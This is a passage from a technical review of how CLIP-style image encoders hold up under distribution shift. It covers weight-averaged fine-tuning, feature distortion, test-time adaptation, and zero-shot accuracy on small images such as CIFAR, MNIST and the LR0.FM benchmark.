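(The zero-shot scores differ slightly from those of Radford and colleagues because Wortsman and colleagues reran the model in different software.)

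The halfway model is more accurate than both of the models it averages on all six test sets, including ImageNet, where those two models score 76.6% and 86.2%. At a = 0.4, the averaged model has the same ImageNet accuracy as the fine-tuned model, 86.2%, and its average accuracy on the shifted sets is 77.3%, which is 8.7 points higher than the fine-tuned model's. Nearly all of that difference is effective robustness.

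Averaging restores only part of the robustness lost in fine-tuning. On ImageNet-V2, the zero-shot model scores 5.7 points above the line fitted by Recht and colleagues, the halfway model 3.4 points above and the fine-tuned model 1.3 points above. The halfway model is the most accurate of the three on ImageNet-V2, but part of its lead over zero-shot CLIP comes from its higher accuracy on ImageNet itself.

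Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiment on ALIGN, a Google model similar to CLIP; BASIC-M, a smaller version of BASIC-L; and a ViT-H/14 trained on JFT-300M, a set of 300 million images with category labels instead of captions.

| Model | ImageNet: zero-shot (%) | Fine-tuned | a = 0.5 | Five shifted sets: zero-shot (%) | Fine-tuned | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 |
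| ALIGN | 76.4 | 88.2 | 86.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 | 78.4 |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 72.9 | 85.4 | 82.9 | 65.3 | 69.8 | 72.1 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 83.4 |

Averaging beat ordinary fine-tuning under shift for every model, by 2.3 to 9.2 points. Fine-tuning alone did not reduce ALIGN's accuracy under shift, and it raised the JFT model's by 4.5 points. Averaging at 0.5 lowered those two models' ImageNet accuracy by about two points. For BASIC-L, the most accurate zero-shot model of the group, the average was still slightly worse under shift than no fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues recommend a = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. On the two CLIP models, using the best single value instead improved average accuracy on the shifted sets by only half a point. Finding that value requires labelled images from the shifted set,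 which a developer often won't have.

### Why averaging can work

Weight averaging is easiest to follow with a linear probe. The zero-shot model and the probe share an encoder and differ only in their class vectors, so averaging their weights is the same as averaging their scores for each class. Suppose zero-shot CLIP gives a drawing of a lighthouse a score of 30 for "lighthouse" and 24 for "obelisk", while the probe gives it 25 and 27. The averages are 27.5 and 25.5, so "lighthouse" wins because its 6-point lead in the zero-shot model is larger than the 2-point lead for "obelisk" in the probe.

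Averaging the two models helps in general only if each has wider margins on the images it is better at. Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern. The probe had wider margins on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model had wider margins under shift. When the two disagreed on images from the shifted sets, the average matched the zero-shot model's prediction more often than the probe's, except on ImageNet-V2. Averaging could correct mistakes only because the two models made different ones.

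That argument does not carry over directly to a fully fine-tuned network, whose scores are not linear in its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starting points typically produces a network no better than guessing. Fine-tuning, however, starts from the zero-shot weights and seems to end close enough to them that every network on the straight line between the two sets of weights still works. At each value of a that Wortsman and colleagues tried, the combined network's accuracy was at least as high as the same weighted average of the two models' accuracies, on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets. Earlier researchers had seen similar straight paths between two fine-tuned copies of one network. Why the middle of the path should be better than both ends is an open problem, as Wortsman and colleagues acknowledge.

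Averaging the weights worked better than simply fine-tuning less. Lower learning rates, shorter training and a penalty for moving away from the zero-shot weights all gave worse combinations of target and shifted accuracy. Only another form of averaging, a running average of the weights kept during training, did as well.

### How fine-tuning can distort an encoder

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) offers an explanation for why fine-tuning can reduce robustness. Developers commonly add a classifier with random weights to the pretrained encoder for the target task. The classifier makes large errors at first, and gradient descent reduces them by changing the classifier and the encoder together. The encoder's output vectors, or features, change most for images like those in the fine-tuning data. The classifier is fitted to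 these changed features, so it works badly on other images, whose features have changed less.

A toy example, invented here along the lines of their theory, can be solved by hand. Each image is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is their sum. The encoder computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to their ideal value of 1. The classifier multiplies the encoder's output by v, whose ideal value is also 1. In every training image, x₂ is 0.

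- A linear probe leaves b₁ and b₂ alone and finds v = 1. It is right on all images, including those where x₂ is not 0.
- Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together. It never changes b₂, because x₂ = 0 makes the gradient for b₂ zero. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, and training stops once v × b₁ = 1. The solution is b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The model is right on every training image, but for a new image with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 its output is 0.79 instead of 1.
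- Fine-tuning from the probe's v = 1 starts with no error, so nothing changes and the model remains right everywhere.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks with two layers. If the pretrained features are perfect and the classifier starts at random, fine-tuning has some error outside the directions that the training data covers at every point in training, so stopping early does not solve the problem. Starting the classifier from a linear probe avoids this error. They also prove that, when the features are imperfect, fine-tuning beats a linear probe on the target data because it can repair the features there. They have no guarantee in that case for fine-tuning that starts from a linear probe, so its value on real networks has to be tested by experiment.

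Kumar and colleagues ran experiments on six target datasets and ten distribution shifts. The encoder was CLIP's ViT-B/16 for ImageNet and a ResNet-50 with one of several kinds of pretraining for the other datasets. They chose the training settings using only target data.

| Method | Average target accuracy (%) | Average shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
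| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The linear probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1. Both were built to replicate the original test sets, so these shifts are small, and the theory predicts an advantage for the probe only when the shift is large. The difference was greatest on DomainNet, where the models trained on sketches and then had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings. Fine-tuning scored 55.5% there, the probe 79.7% and the combination 80.7%.

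On Living-17, where a model might be trained on black bears and tested on polar bears, fine-tuning moved the features of target images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. This matches the direction of the difference in the theory, but the difference is small, and in the theory the features outside the training directions do not move at all. Fitting the classifier first cut both distances roughly twentyfold. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate on the shifted test data, which gives fine-tuning an unfair advantage, it averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe.

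Their ImageNet results can be compared with those of Wortsman and colleagues, who used the same CLIP model. The table shows averages over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet (%) | Four shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (Wortsman and colleagues) | 68.3 | 59.4 |
| Fine-tuned from a random classifier (Kumar and colleagues) | 81.7 | 48.1 |
| Fine-tuned from the zero-shot classifier (Wortsman and colleagues) | 81.3 | 54.9 |
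| Linear probe, then fine-tuned (Kumar and colleagues) | 81.7 | about 60.6 |
| Weights averaged at a = 0.5 (Wortsman and colleagues) | 81.7 | 64.4 |

(The figure of 60.6 follows from the overall average of Kumar and colleagues and their scores on the other six shifts.)

The order mostly fits the feature-distortion account, since a better starting classifier goes with a smaller loss. But starting from a random classifier cannot fully explain the loss, because Wortsman and colleagues started from class vectors produced by CLIP's text encoder, and their fine-tuned model still lost 4.5 points compared with zero-shot CLIP. Perhaps those vectors were not good enough, since a linear probe is more than ten points better on ImageNet. The two groups also used different training settings, which alone can change accuracy under shift by several points, so weight averaging's 3.8-point lead over the two-step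 method is only suggestive.

### Camera traps and satellite images

ImageNet is an unusual target task because CLIP is good at it before any fine-tuning. WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practice, includes harder tasks. Its iWildCam dataset contains camera-trap photographs of 182 animal species, and the test photographs come from cameras in places that the training set does not cover. The score is macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms for each species and then averages over species, so that rare species count as much as common ones. FMoW, also in WILDS, contains satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use, with a shift in both region and time. Its score under shift is the accuracy in the region where the model does worst.

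| Score (%) | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, target | 28.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| FMoW, shifted (worst region) | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| iWildCam, target | 15.1 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| iWildCam, shifted | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |

In these results from Wortsman and colleagues, fine-tuning nearly doubles the shifted score on FMoW and more than doubles it on iWildCam. Target and shifted accuracy conflict on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A because zero-shot CLIP already does well there, so fine-tuning can reduce its accuracy. Zero-shot accuracy on FMoW is low, which leaves little to reduce. Fine-tuning does widen the gap between target and shifted scores on FMoW from 4 points to 27, but few users would prefer a model that performs equally badly in every region.

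More surprisingly, averaging with such a weak zero-shot model improves the result further, by 3.5 points on FMoW and 6.2 on iWildCam. However, *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that WiSE-FT at a = 0.5 improved every fine-tuning method it compared on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong, but made them worse on iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP is weak. Singh and colleagues did find an improvement on iWildCam, though, with ViT-B/16. The outcome probably depends on the model and on how far fine-tuning has moved the weights, so a developer with a specialist task should test several values of a instead of assuming that 0.5 is safe.

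Fitting the classifier first also has mixed results on satellite images. Kumar and colleagues trained on FMoW images from North America and tested on Africa and Europe as the shifted data. Fine-tuning scored 56.5% on North America and 32.0% on the other two continents. The two-step method scored 51.8% and 36.8%, so it gained about as much accuracy under shift as it lost on North America. They suggest that the pretrained features may not have been good enough for this task.

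### When labels are few

All of these methods assume a large labelled training set, which an ecologist with photographs of a rare species or a hospital with a few annotated slides may not have. Singh and colleagues tested training sets of 1, 5 or about 13 images per class on ImageNet, 1,370 to 25,931 images on iWildCam and 3,000 to 30,000 on Camelyon. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a classifier on top. Every row uses a ViT-B/16 encoder, and the scores are averages over the three training set sizes. DINO, an early predecessor of DINOv3, learned from ImageNet's images without their labels.

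| Target / shifted accuracy (%) | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 67.9 / 57.4 | 9.7 / 16.8 | 50.5 / 51.6 |
| CLIP with trained classifier | 50.8 / 27.5 | 23.8 / 19.1 | 84.9 / 77.3 |
| DINO with trained classifier | 56.7 / 22.0 | 27.4 / 19.8 | 86.9 / 84.3 |

On ImageNet, training a new classifier on a few labeled photographs works worse than using CLIP without labels, because the new classifier discards what CLIP learned from captions and has too few photographs to make up for it. The other two datasets require labels, and CLIP's web-scale pretraining gives no advantage on them. DINO, pretrained on about 1.3 million images, scores 7 points higher than CLIP on slides from unfamiliar hospitals.

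Weight averaging lets CLIP benefit from a small number of ImageNet labels. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on 16 images per class and averaged its weights equally with those of the zero-shot model (a = 0.5). Accuracy rose from the zero-shot model's 68.3% to 72.4% on ImageNet, from 77.6% to 78.5% on ImageNet-R and from 48.2% to 49.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. The 2021 linear probe, also trained on 16 images per class, had no such advantage over zero-shot CLIP. They also varied the number of labels on seven datasets, training only the classifier. With one image per class, the best mixtures were close to the zero-shot model, and the best value of a rose with more images.

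Singh and colleagues conclude that WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only method they tried that significantly improved robustness across their datasets and most training set sizes. But for Camelyon they set a to 1, which in the formula gives the fine-tuned model with no averaging. The Camelyon result therefore supports fine-tuning CLIP on tumour slides but is not evidence for averaging. Effective robustness is also hard to interpret on Camelyon because the fitted line explained only half of the variation among standard models.

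### Newer ways to fine-tune

Several later methods build the protection into training instead of averaging afterwards. *StarFT* (2025) and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describe the main ones:

- FLYP writes each label as a caption and continues training both of CLIP's encoders with the original matching objective.
- CaRot adds to FLYP a requirement that the model's predictions stay close to those of a running average of its own weights.
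- CAR-FT trains the image encoder while preserving how it relates pictures to context templates written for the text encoder.
- Lipsum-FT uses random texts to keep the relation between the image and text encoders close to what it was before fine-tuning.

These fine-tuning methods have no settled ranking. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) compares its own method with eight alternatives, including FLYP, CAR-FT, Lipsum-FT and CaRot, on four CLIP encoders under one training protocol, and claims consistent gains over all eight. The 2026 paper on the sparse-autoencoder method claims that it matches the best existing methods on ViT-B/16 and beats other methods that train only the image encoder. In both cases, the people who ran the comparison had designed one of the methods. Both comparisons also rely on ImageNet and its usual shifted test sets, where there may be little room to improve on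 plain weight averaging.

Tests outside this setting are less favourable. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) examines visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about pictures. WiSE-FT lowered accuracy there on both the target data and the shifted data. Ordinary fine-tuning had not reduced robustness, and the zero-shot model was much less accurate than the fine-tuned one, so averaging the two mixed in a worse model without any benefit. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) fine-tunes a model on one of the ImageNet-related shifted sets, measures the change in accuracy on the others, and repeats this with each set in turn. It finds that models pretrained on large datasets can still lose robustness when fine-tuned.

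Averaging the weights is therefore most dependable when zero-shot accuracy under the shift is already good and fine-tuning reduces it. In that case, averaging recovers much or all of the lost accuracy while reducing target-task accuracy only slightly. This held for both CLIP models and for BASIC, and the 2025 DomainNet results are consistent with it. For specialist images, fine-tuning itself gives a large gain, but the gains from averaging vary between studies.

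### Adapting without any labels

Test-time adaptation methods try to avoid labelled data by adjusting the model or its answers as unlabelled test images arrive. Huang and colleagues ran more than 20 such methods for CLIP in a single codebase, mainly with ViT-B/16.

A typical example is TPT, which treats each test image separately:

1. Make many altered copies of the image, for instance by cropping it in different places.
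2. Classify every copy and keep those with the most confident predictions.
3. Adjust a few trainable vectors in the text prompt so that the average prediction over the kept copies becomes more certain.
4. Classify the image with the adjusted prompt, then reset the prompt for the next image.

TPS works similarly but adjusts the class vectors directly. ZERO omits the adjustment and takes a vote among the predictions for the confident copies. OnZeta uses its predictions on earlier images to estimate how common each class is. DeYO retrains the encoder's normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network.

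| Accuracy (%) | Four natural shifts | Ten other datasets | Corruptions (ImageNet-C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| TPT | 59.9 | 65.0 | 25.6 |
| TPS | 63.0 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| ZERO | 60.9 | 64.1 | 23.0 |
| OnZeta | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |
| DeYO | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |

The natural shifts are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and the ten other datasets include EuroSAT and sets of pet, aircraft and texture images. A different method scores highest in each column. Huang and colleagues think this is because blur and noise disturb the low-level statistics that normalisation layers control, while methods that gather information across many images do better on unfamiliar classes. On EuroSAT, OnZeta raised accuracy from 42.0% to 58.0%, but TPS reached only 42.6%.

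Some of the improvement on natural shifts may come from a weak baseline. Wortsman and colleagues measured 59.4% accuracy for zero-shot ViT-B/16 on the same four sets, 2.2 points more than Huang and colleagues did, probably because they averaged over more caption templates. Against that baseline, TPS gains 3.6 points instead of 5.8, and TPT gains almost nothing.

The adjustment step also improves accuracy less than its running time suggests. Raising the number of TPT's steps from 1 to 20 increased accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. Increasing the number of copies while keeping a single step raised accuracy by a similar 3.8 points for TPT and by 7.5 points for TPS. ZERO does better than TPT on natural shifts without any training.

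Methods that adapt without labels can also fail badly, because they learn from their own predictions, including wrong ones. When Huang and colleagues removed TPT's resets and let its changes accumulate, accuracy dropped below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%. On corrupted images, two of the methods they tested, R-TPT and BCA, scored under 5%, while CLIP with no adaptation scored 25.5%. In deployment, there would be no labels with which to detect such a collapse.

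## CIFAR and MNIST: zero-shot recognition of very small images

The shifted versions of ImageNet change the style, setting or selection of the pictures, but most of the pictures are still ordinary in size. Some older test sets contain images far smaller than the input size of an encoder such as CLIP's. The classes in these sets are easy to tell apart in a normal photograph, so most of CLIP's errors on them should come from the images themselves.

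CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, and its test set has 1,000 images of each. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, he and two colleagues took the pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that other researchers had built by sending nouns to image search engines and keeping only tiny versions of the results. CIFAR-100 has the same source, image size and number of images, but divides them among 100 classes. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels.

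Radford and colleagues doubt that CIFAR-10 measures any real task, since no practical application requires sorting pictures into its ten classes, which include frogs and trucks. They treat CLIP's zero-shot score on it mainly as a measure of robustness to distribution shift.

### What enlargement does to a small photograph

Most CLIP encoders take 224-by-224-pixel images. The software therefore has to enlarge a CIFAR image sevenfold in each direction, from 1,024 pixels to 50,176. It computes each new pixel from nearby original ones, usually as a weighted average. The enlarged image is smoother but has no more detail.

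ViT-B/16 then cuts the enlarged picture into 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide. Because the picture was enlarged sevenfold, a patch covers only about 2.3 original pixels in each direction, or about five in total. The encoder still receives 768 numbers per patch (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), but nearly all of them are blends of the same few values. A patch this size might show a cat's eye or part of a wheel in an ordinary photograph, but in an enlarged CIFAR image it shows only blurred colour. The object's outline and colours remain visible, while fur, feathers and lettering mostly do not.

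Giving the encoder a larger input does not help on CIFAR, because enlarging a 32-pixel image adds no detail. Radford and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels, then trained it for one more pass through the data at 336 to make a second version. With linear probes, the larger input raised accuracy from 83.9% to 85.4% on ImageNet, where large photographs keep more detail at 336 pixels. Accuracy went from 98.0% to 97.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.5% to 87.4% on CIFAR-100.

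### The same classes at 96 pixels

A low score on CIFAR-10 could mean that CLIP has trouble with the classes or with the images. STL-10 helps to separate the two because it shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, with monkeys in place of frogs, but its images are larger, at 96 pixels wide. They need enlarging only 2.3 times, so a 16-pixel patch covers nearly seven original pixels in each direction.

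| Zero-shot accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Difference (points) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 15.7 | 49.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 91.6 | 98.2 | 6.6 | 68.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 3.1 | 77.9 |

All three encoders can recognize the classes. Even the ResNet-101 version misclassifies fewer than 4% of STL-10 images, but it misclassifies 19% of CIFAR-10 images. Most of the CIFAR-10 errors are therefore due to the kind of image rather than the classes.

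The difference shrinks from 15.7 points to 3.1 as the encoders improve, but much of this is an effect of the percentage scale rather than greater robustness, because ViT-L/14 makes few errors on either set. Odds allow a better comparison, and they underlie the logit scale that Taori and colleagues used for ImageNet. The ResNet-101 version is right about 29 times for each error on STL-10 and 4.3 times on CIFAR-10, a ratio of 6.9. The ratio is 5.0 for ViT-B/16 and 5.6 for ViT-L/14. By this measure, ViT-L/14 is better than ViT-B/16 on both sets but loses about as much when the images are smaller. Three encoders are too few to fit a line, but the results look more like a single trend linking accuracy on the two sets than like one encoder rising above that trend.

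The missing detail does not explain all of the errors, either. A linear probe on ViT-L/14 classifies 98.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so nearly all of them contain enough information to identify the object. The ResNet-101 version gets 81.0% zero-shot and 91.1% with a probe trained on 50,000 labelled examples. At least 6.9 points of its remaining error must therefore come from how its encoder represents the images.

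CIFAR-10 and STL-10 differ in more than image size. STL-10's labelled pictures come from ImageNet, which drew mostly on Flickr, while CIFAR-10's came from search engines. The two groups of annotators may also have accepted different pictures. CIFAR-10's frogs may be harder to recognise than STL-10's monkeys, but one class in ten cannot account for a 15.7-point difference. Even if the ResNet-101 version had missed every frog, nine points of its CIFAR-10 error would have come from the other nine classes. A cleaner test would compare the same photographs at different sizes, as the later LR0.FM benchmark did with 66 image encoders.

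### Scale-based augmentation

Radford and colleagues also found that CLIP was weak on small images when they compared linear probes on 27 datasets. The best CLIP encoder beat Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 on most of them, but the EfficientNet was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had trained CLIP without scale-based data augmentation.

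Augmentation means randomly altering the training images to make them more varied. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy: FixEfficientNet* (2020) describes the scale-based kind, which cuts a rectangle from a random place in the photograph and resizes it to the network's input size. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) gives the common settings, in which the rectangle covers 8% to 100% of the photograph. The same dog may fill the input one time and take up a third of its width another time. CLIP's only augmentation was a random square crop from an already resized image, so objects appeared at nearly the same scale each time.

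Training on small crops also exposes a network to enlarged images. In a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, a square crop covering 8% of the area is about 122 pixels wide, and the software enlarges it 1.8 times to fill a 224-pixel input. A CIFAR image needs a sevenfold enlargement, so the augmentation would prepare a network for only part of the change.

Radford and colleagues did not test their suspicion by retraining CLIP with different crops. Their linear-probe results do allow a rough check:

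| Linear-probe accuracy (%) | ImageNet | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.9 | 97.1 | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 75.7 | 97.8 | 91.1 | 73.5 |
| CLIP ResNet-50x64 | 83.6 | 99.1 | 94.1 | 78.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 76.1 | 98.3 | 95.1 | 80.5 |

EfficientNet-B0, a small network trained on ImageNet, scores slightly below CLIP's ResNet-101 on STL-10 but above it on both CIFAR sets, which fits the suspicion. The last two rows fit it less well. ViT-B/32 was trained with the same crops as the other CLIP models, yet it beats EfficientNet-B0 by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on CIFAR-100. It even beats CLIP's largest ResNet, which is 7.5 points better on ImageNet. For small images, the type of network seems to matter at least as much as the augmentation.

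Differences in training data and input size, as well as in crops, complicate the comparison between CLIP and EfficientNet-L2, whose largest version takes inputs 800 pixels wide.

### When objects change size between training and testing

Scale-based augmentation makes objects appear larger in training than in testing, as Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues described in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019). Random crops zoom in on parts of a photograph during training, but testers normally use nearly the whole photograph. The sizes therefore differ even when the training and test inputs have the same number of pixels.

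The size of the effect follows from the common settings. Suppose an object takes up a fraction f of the width of a square photograph.

- In training, the software cuts out a square whose side is s times the side of the photograph and resizes it to 224 pixels. The object is then 224 × f / s pixels wide.
- In testing, it resizes the whole photograph to 256 pixels (224 divided by 0.875) and keeps the central 224. The object is then 256 × f pixels wide.

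The ratio of an object's width in testing to its width in training is 256 × s / 224, or about 1.14 × s. If the crop's share of the photograph's area, s², is equally likely to take any value between 0.08 and 1, the average of s is about 0.71 and the average ratio is about 0.81. A dog that takes up 40% of the photograph's width is 102 pixels wide in testing, but about 127 pixels wide in a training crop that covers half of the photograph's area.

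Touvron and colleagues use a ratio of about 0.80 in their example, so they enlarge the test image by a factor of 1/0.80, or 1.25. They also enlarge the final crop by the same factor, from 224 to 280 pixels, because a 224-pixel crop would now show less of the picture and could cut off part of a tightly framed object. But giving a network a larger input than it trained on changes the statistics of its internal values, and the later layers are not adjusted to the change. A short round of fine-tuning at the new size corrects this. Radford and colleagues modelled the extra training of ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels on this method.

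This mismatch is a distribution shift that the developers create themselves, with no change in the photographs. On CIFAR, however, the main problem is probably lack of detail. Objects in CIFAR images usually fill much of the frame, so after enlargement they are as big as objects in ordinary photographs. Changing the crop at test time cannot restore the missing detail.

### Handwritten digits

MNIST images are slightly smaller than CIFAR images, but a digit can be recognized from far fewer pixels than an object such as a frog. Researchers have long treated MNIST as a beginner's exercise, yet zero-shot CLIP reached only 88% accuracy on it with its best encoder. Radford and colleagues point out that logistic regression on the raw pixels, a very simple method, does better.

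The comparison is harsh, because the logistic regression learns from 60,000 labelled MNIST digits and faces no distribution shift when it is tested on more of them. CLIP had to recognise the digits from written class names alone. Still, it had no such trouble with small photographs:

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, zero-shot | CIFAR-10, linear probe | MNIST, zero-shot | MNIST, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
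| CLIP ResNet-101 | 81.0 | 91.1 | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 91.6 | 96.2 | 56.0 | 99.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 96.2 | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.2 |

Linear probes trained on labelled digits exceed 98% accuracy on MNIST with every one of these encoders. The image vectors therefore distinguish a 3 from an 8, and image size is not the main cause of the zero-shot errors. The zero-shot classifier fails because the vectors for handwritten digits do not match the text encoder's vectors for their names well. On CIFAR-10 the image and text vectors match much better, and the remaining errors are due more to the images.

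CLIP can read some other kinds of text, and Radford and colleagues found that it did best on digitally rendered words, which are common on the web. It did worse on numbers. On SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, it read 51% of the full numbers correctly. The researchers noticed that it struggled with repeated digits and with blurry, low-resolution images.

### Recent scores

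The wording of the class names also affects the MNIST result. *MYOPIA* (2026) tested CLIP's ViT-B/32 and measured 89.0% on CIFAR-10 but only 21.6% on MNIST, where guessing gives about 10%. Replacing each class name with a one-sentence description raised the MNIST score to 32.7% and lowered the CIFAR-10 score to 86.5%. Both MNIST scores are far below the 56.0% that Radford and colleagues reported for the similar ViT-B/16, and different wording is a likely reason for the gap. A third method, which first divided the digits by their number of closed loops, scored 10.8%. *MYOPIA* suggests that this may be partly because a group of digits defined this way has no natural short caption.

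The same paper compares CLIP with generative vision-language models, which answer in free text. The best of them was slightly worse than ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-10 and substantially better on MNIST. Poor zero-shot digit recognition is therefore not common to all models trained on images and text.

These measurements were made in 2026 on an encoder from 2021. Newer encoders such as SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder are clearly better on ImageNet and may well be better on CIFAR, although there is little room to improve on ViT-L/14's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and almost none on STL-10. Their ImageNet scores are a poor basis for predicting their accuracy on MNIST. For example, CLIP's ViT-B/16 is about six points more accurate than its ResNet-101 on ImageNet but three points less accurate on MNIST.

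### Does CLIP generalise, or has it seen more?

Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for images resembling MNIST digits, using both near-duplicate detection and similarity of content, and found almost none. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of deep learning models generalising poorly beyond their training data. In their view, it avoids the problem by training on a collection so large and varied that most test images resemble something in it, though MNIST images are an exception.

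The contrast with CIFAR supports this view. The CIFAR photographs came from the web, as CLIP's training images did. Websites contain many thumbnails, so CLIP's training data probably includes many small, blurry pictures of cats and trucks with suitable captions. This is a guess, because the dataset is private, and the duplicate search cannot confirm or rule it out. Radford and colleagues noticed that many of the duplicates the search reported for CIFAR-100 were false, because different birds or planes look alike at low resolution.

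Data coverage cannot be the whole explanation, though. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 were trained on the same data, which contains very few MNIST-like digits, yet their zero-shot scores on MNIST differ by 31 points. The larger encoder connects handwritten digits to their names far more often, perhaps by way of printed numbers. ViT-L/14's 87% accuracy on a kind of image almost absent from its training data is also real, if incomplete, generalisation. The linear probes support this, since even the weaker encoders separate the digits well once a classifier is trained on labels.

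The conclusion of Radford and colleagues therefore seems right about where CLIP is likely to fail, but too strong as an explanation of how it succeeds. It also relies heavily on MNIST, which differs from CLIP's usual training images in subject, style and likely captions, as well as in rarity. A direct test would be to remove one kind of image from the training data and retrain the model, as researchers later did with drawings and paintings to create LAION-Natural.

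## LR0.FM: 66 image encoders on photographs reduced to 16 by 16 pixels

*LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) tested 66 image encoders zero-shot on 15 datasets, using the same photographs at several sizes. This measures the effect of image size more directly than comparing CIFAR-10 with STL-10 does.

The 66 encoders come from ten model families. Nine of the encoders are OpenAI's original CLIP models, five ResNets and four vision transformers. Another 39 belong to OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP, CLIPA, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, which keep CLIP's basic design but change the data or the training recipe. The other 18 belong to CoCa, M2-Encoder, ALBEF and BLIP, which combine image and text in more elaborate ways. Training sets range from 4 million image-caption pairs for the smallest ALBEF model to 10 billion for SigLIP.

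The datasets are ImageNet, its shifted versions V2, A, R and Sketch, and ten others, which include textures, food, pet breeds, aircraft types and the satellite images of EuroSAT. Pathak and colleagues used bicubic interpolation, a standard kind of weighted averaging, to shrink every image to 128, 64, 32 or 16 pixels a side and then enlarge it to the encoder's usual input size, between 224 and 512 pixels. This shift is synthetic, and, as with CIFAR images, the enlargement adds no detail. When a 16-by-16 image is enlarged to 224 pixels a side, each patch that ViT-B/16 processes covers little more than one of the original 256 pixels.

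### Where accuracy begins to fall

The results for three encoders of the same type and nearly the same size show the general pattern:

| Average accuracy over 15 datasets (%) | Full size (224) | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02-CLIP-B/16 | 69.6 | 68.8 | 65.2 | 53.5 | 28.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 70.4 | 68.3 | 63.6 | 49.8 | 24.8 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-B/16 | 69.4 | 68.5 | 62.9 | 47.0 | 23.4 |

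Reducing images from 224 to 128 pixels a side discards two thirds of the pixels but lowers the EVA encoder's accuracy by less than one point. The next three halvings, to 64, 32 and 16 pixels, lower it by a further 3.6, 11.7 and 25.4 points. Across all the encoders, Pathak and colleagues found that accuracy starts to fall at about 64 pixels and falls steeply below 32.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. CLIP's ViT-B/16 got 91.6% of CIFAR-10's 32-pixel photographs right, but at that size it keeps on average only 53% of its full-size accuracy on the LR0.FM datasets. CIFAR-10's ten classes differ mostly in outline and colour, while 37 breeds of pet or 100 types of aircraft differ in details that a 32-pixel image has lost. The encoders were most robust on datasets such as Caltech101, which has 101 kinds of object, and least robust on ones such as ImageNet-A.

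The three encoders in the table are within one point of each other at full size, but 6.5 points apart at 32 pixels and 4.7 apart at 16. OpenCLIP is the most accurate on full-size images, and EVA is the most accurate at every reduced size. Full-size accuracy therefore does not explain these differences. This is some evidence that handling small images is partly a separate capability, although Pathak and colleagues did not fit a line, and averages over 15 datasets can hide large differences between datasets.

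### Retained accuracy near chance

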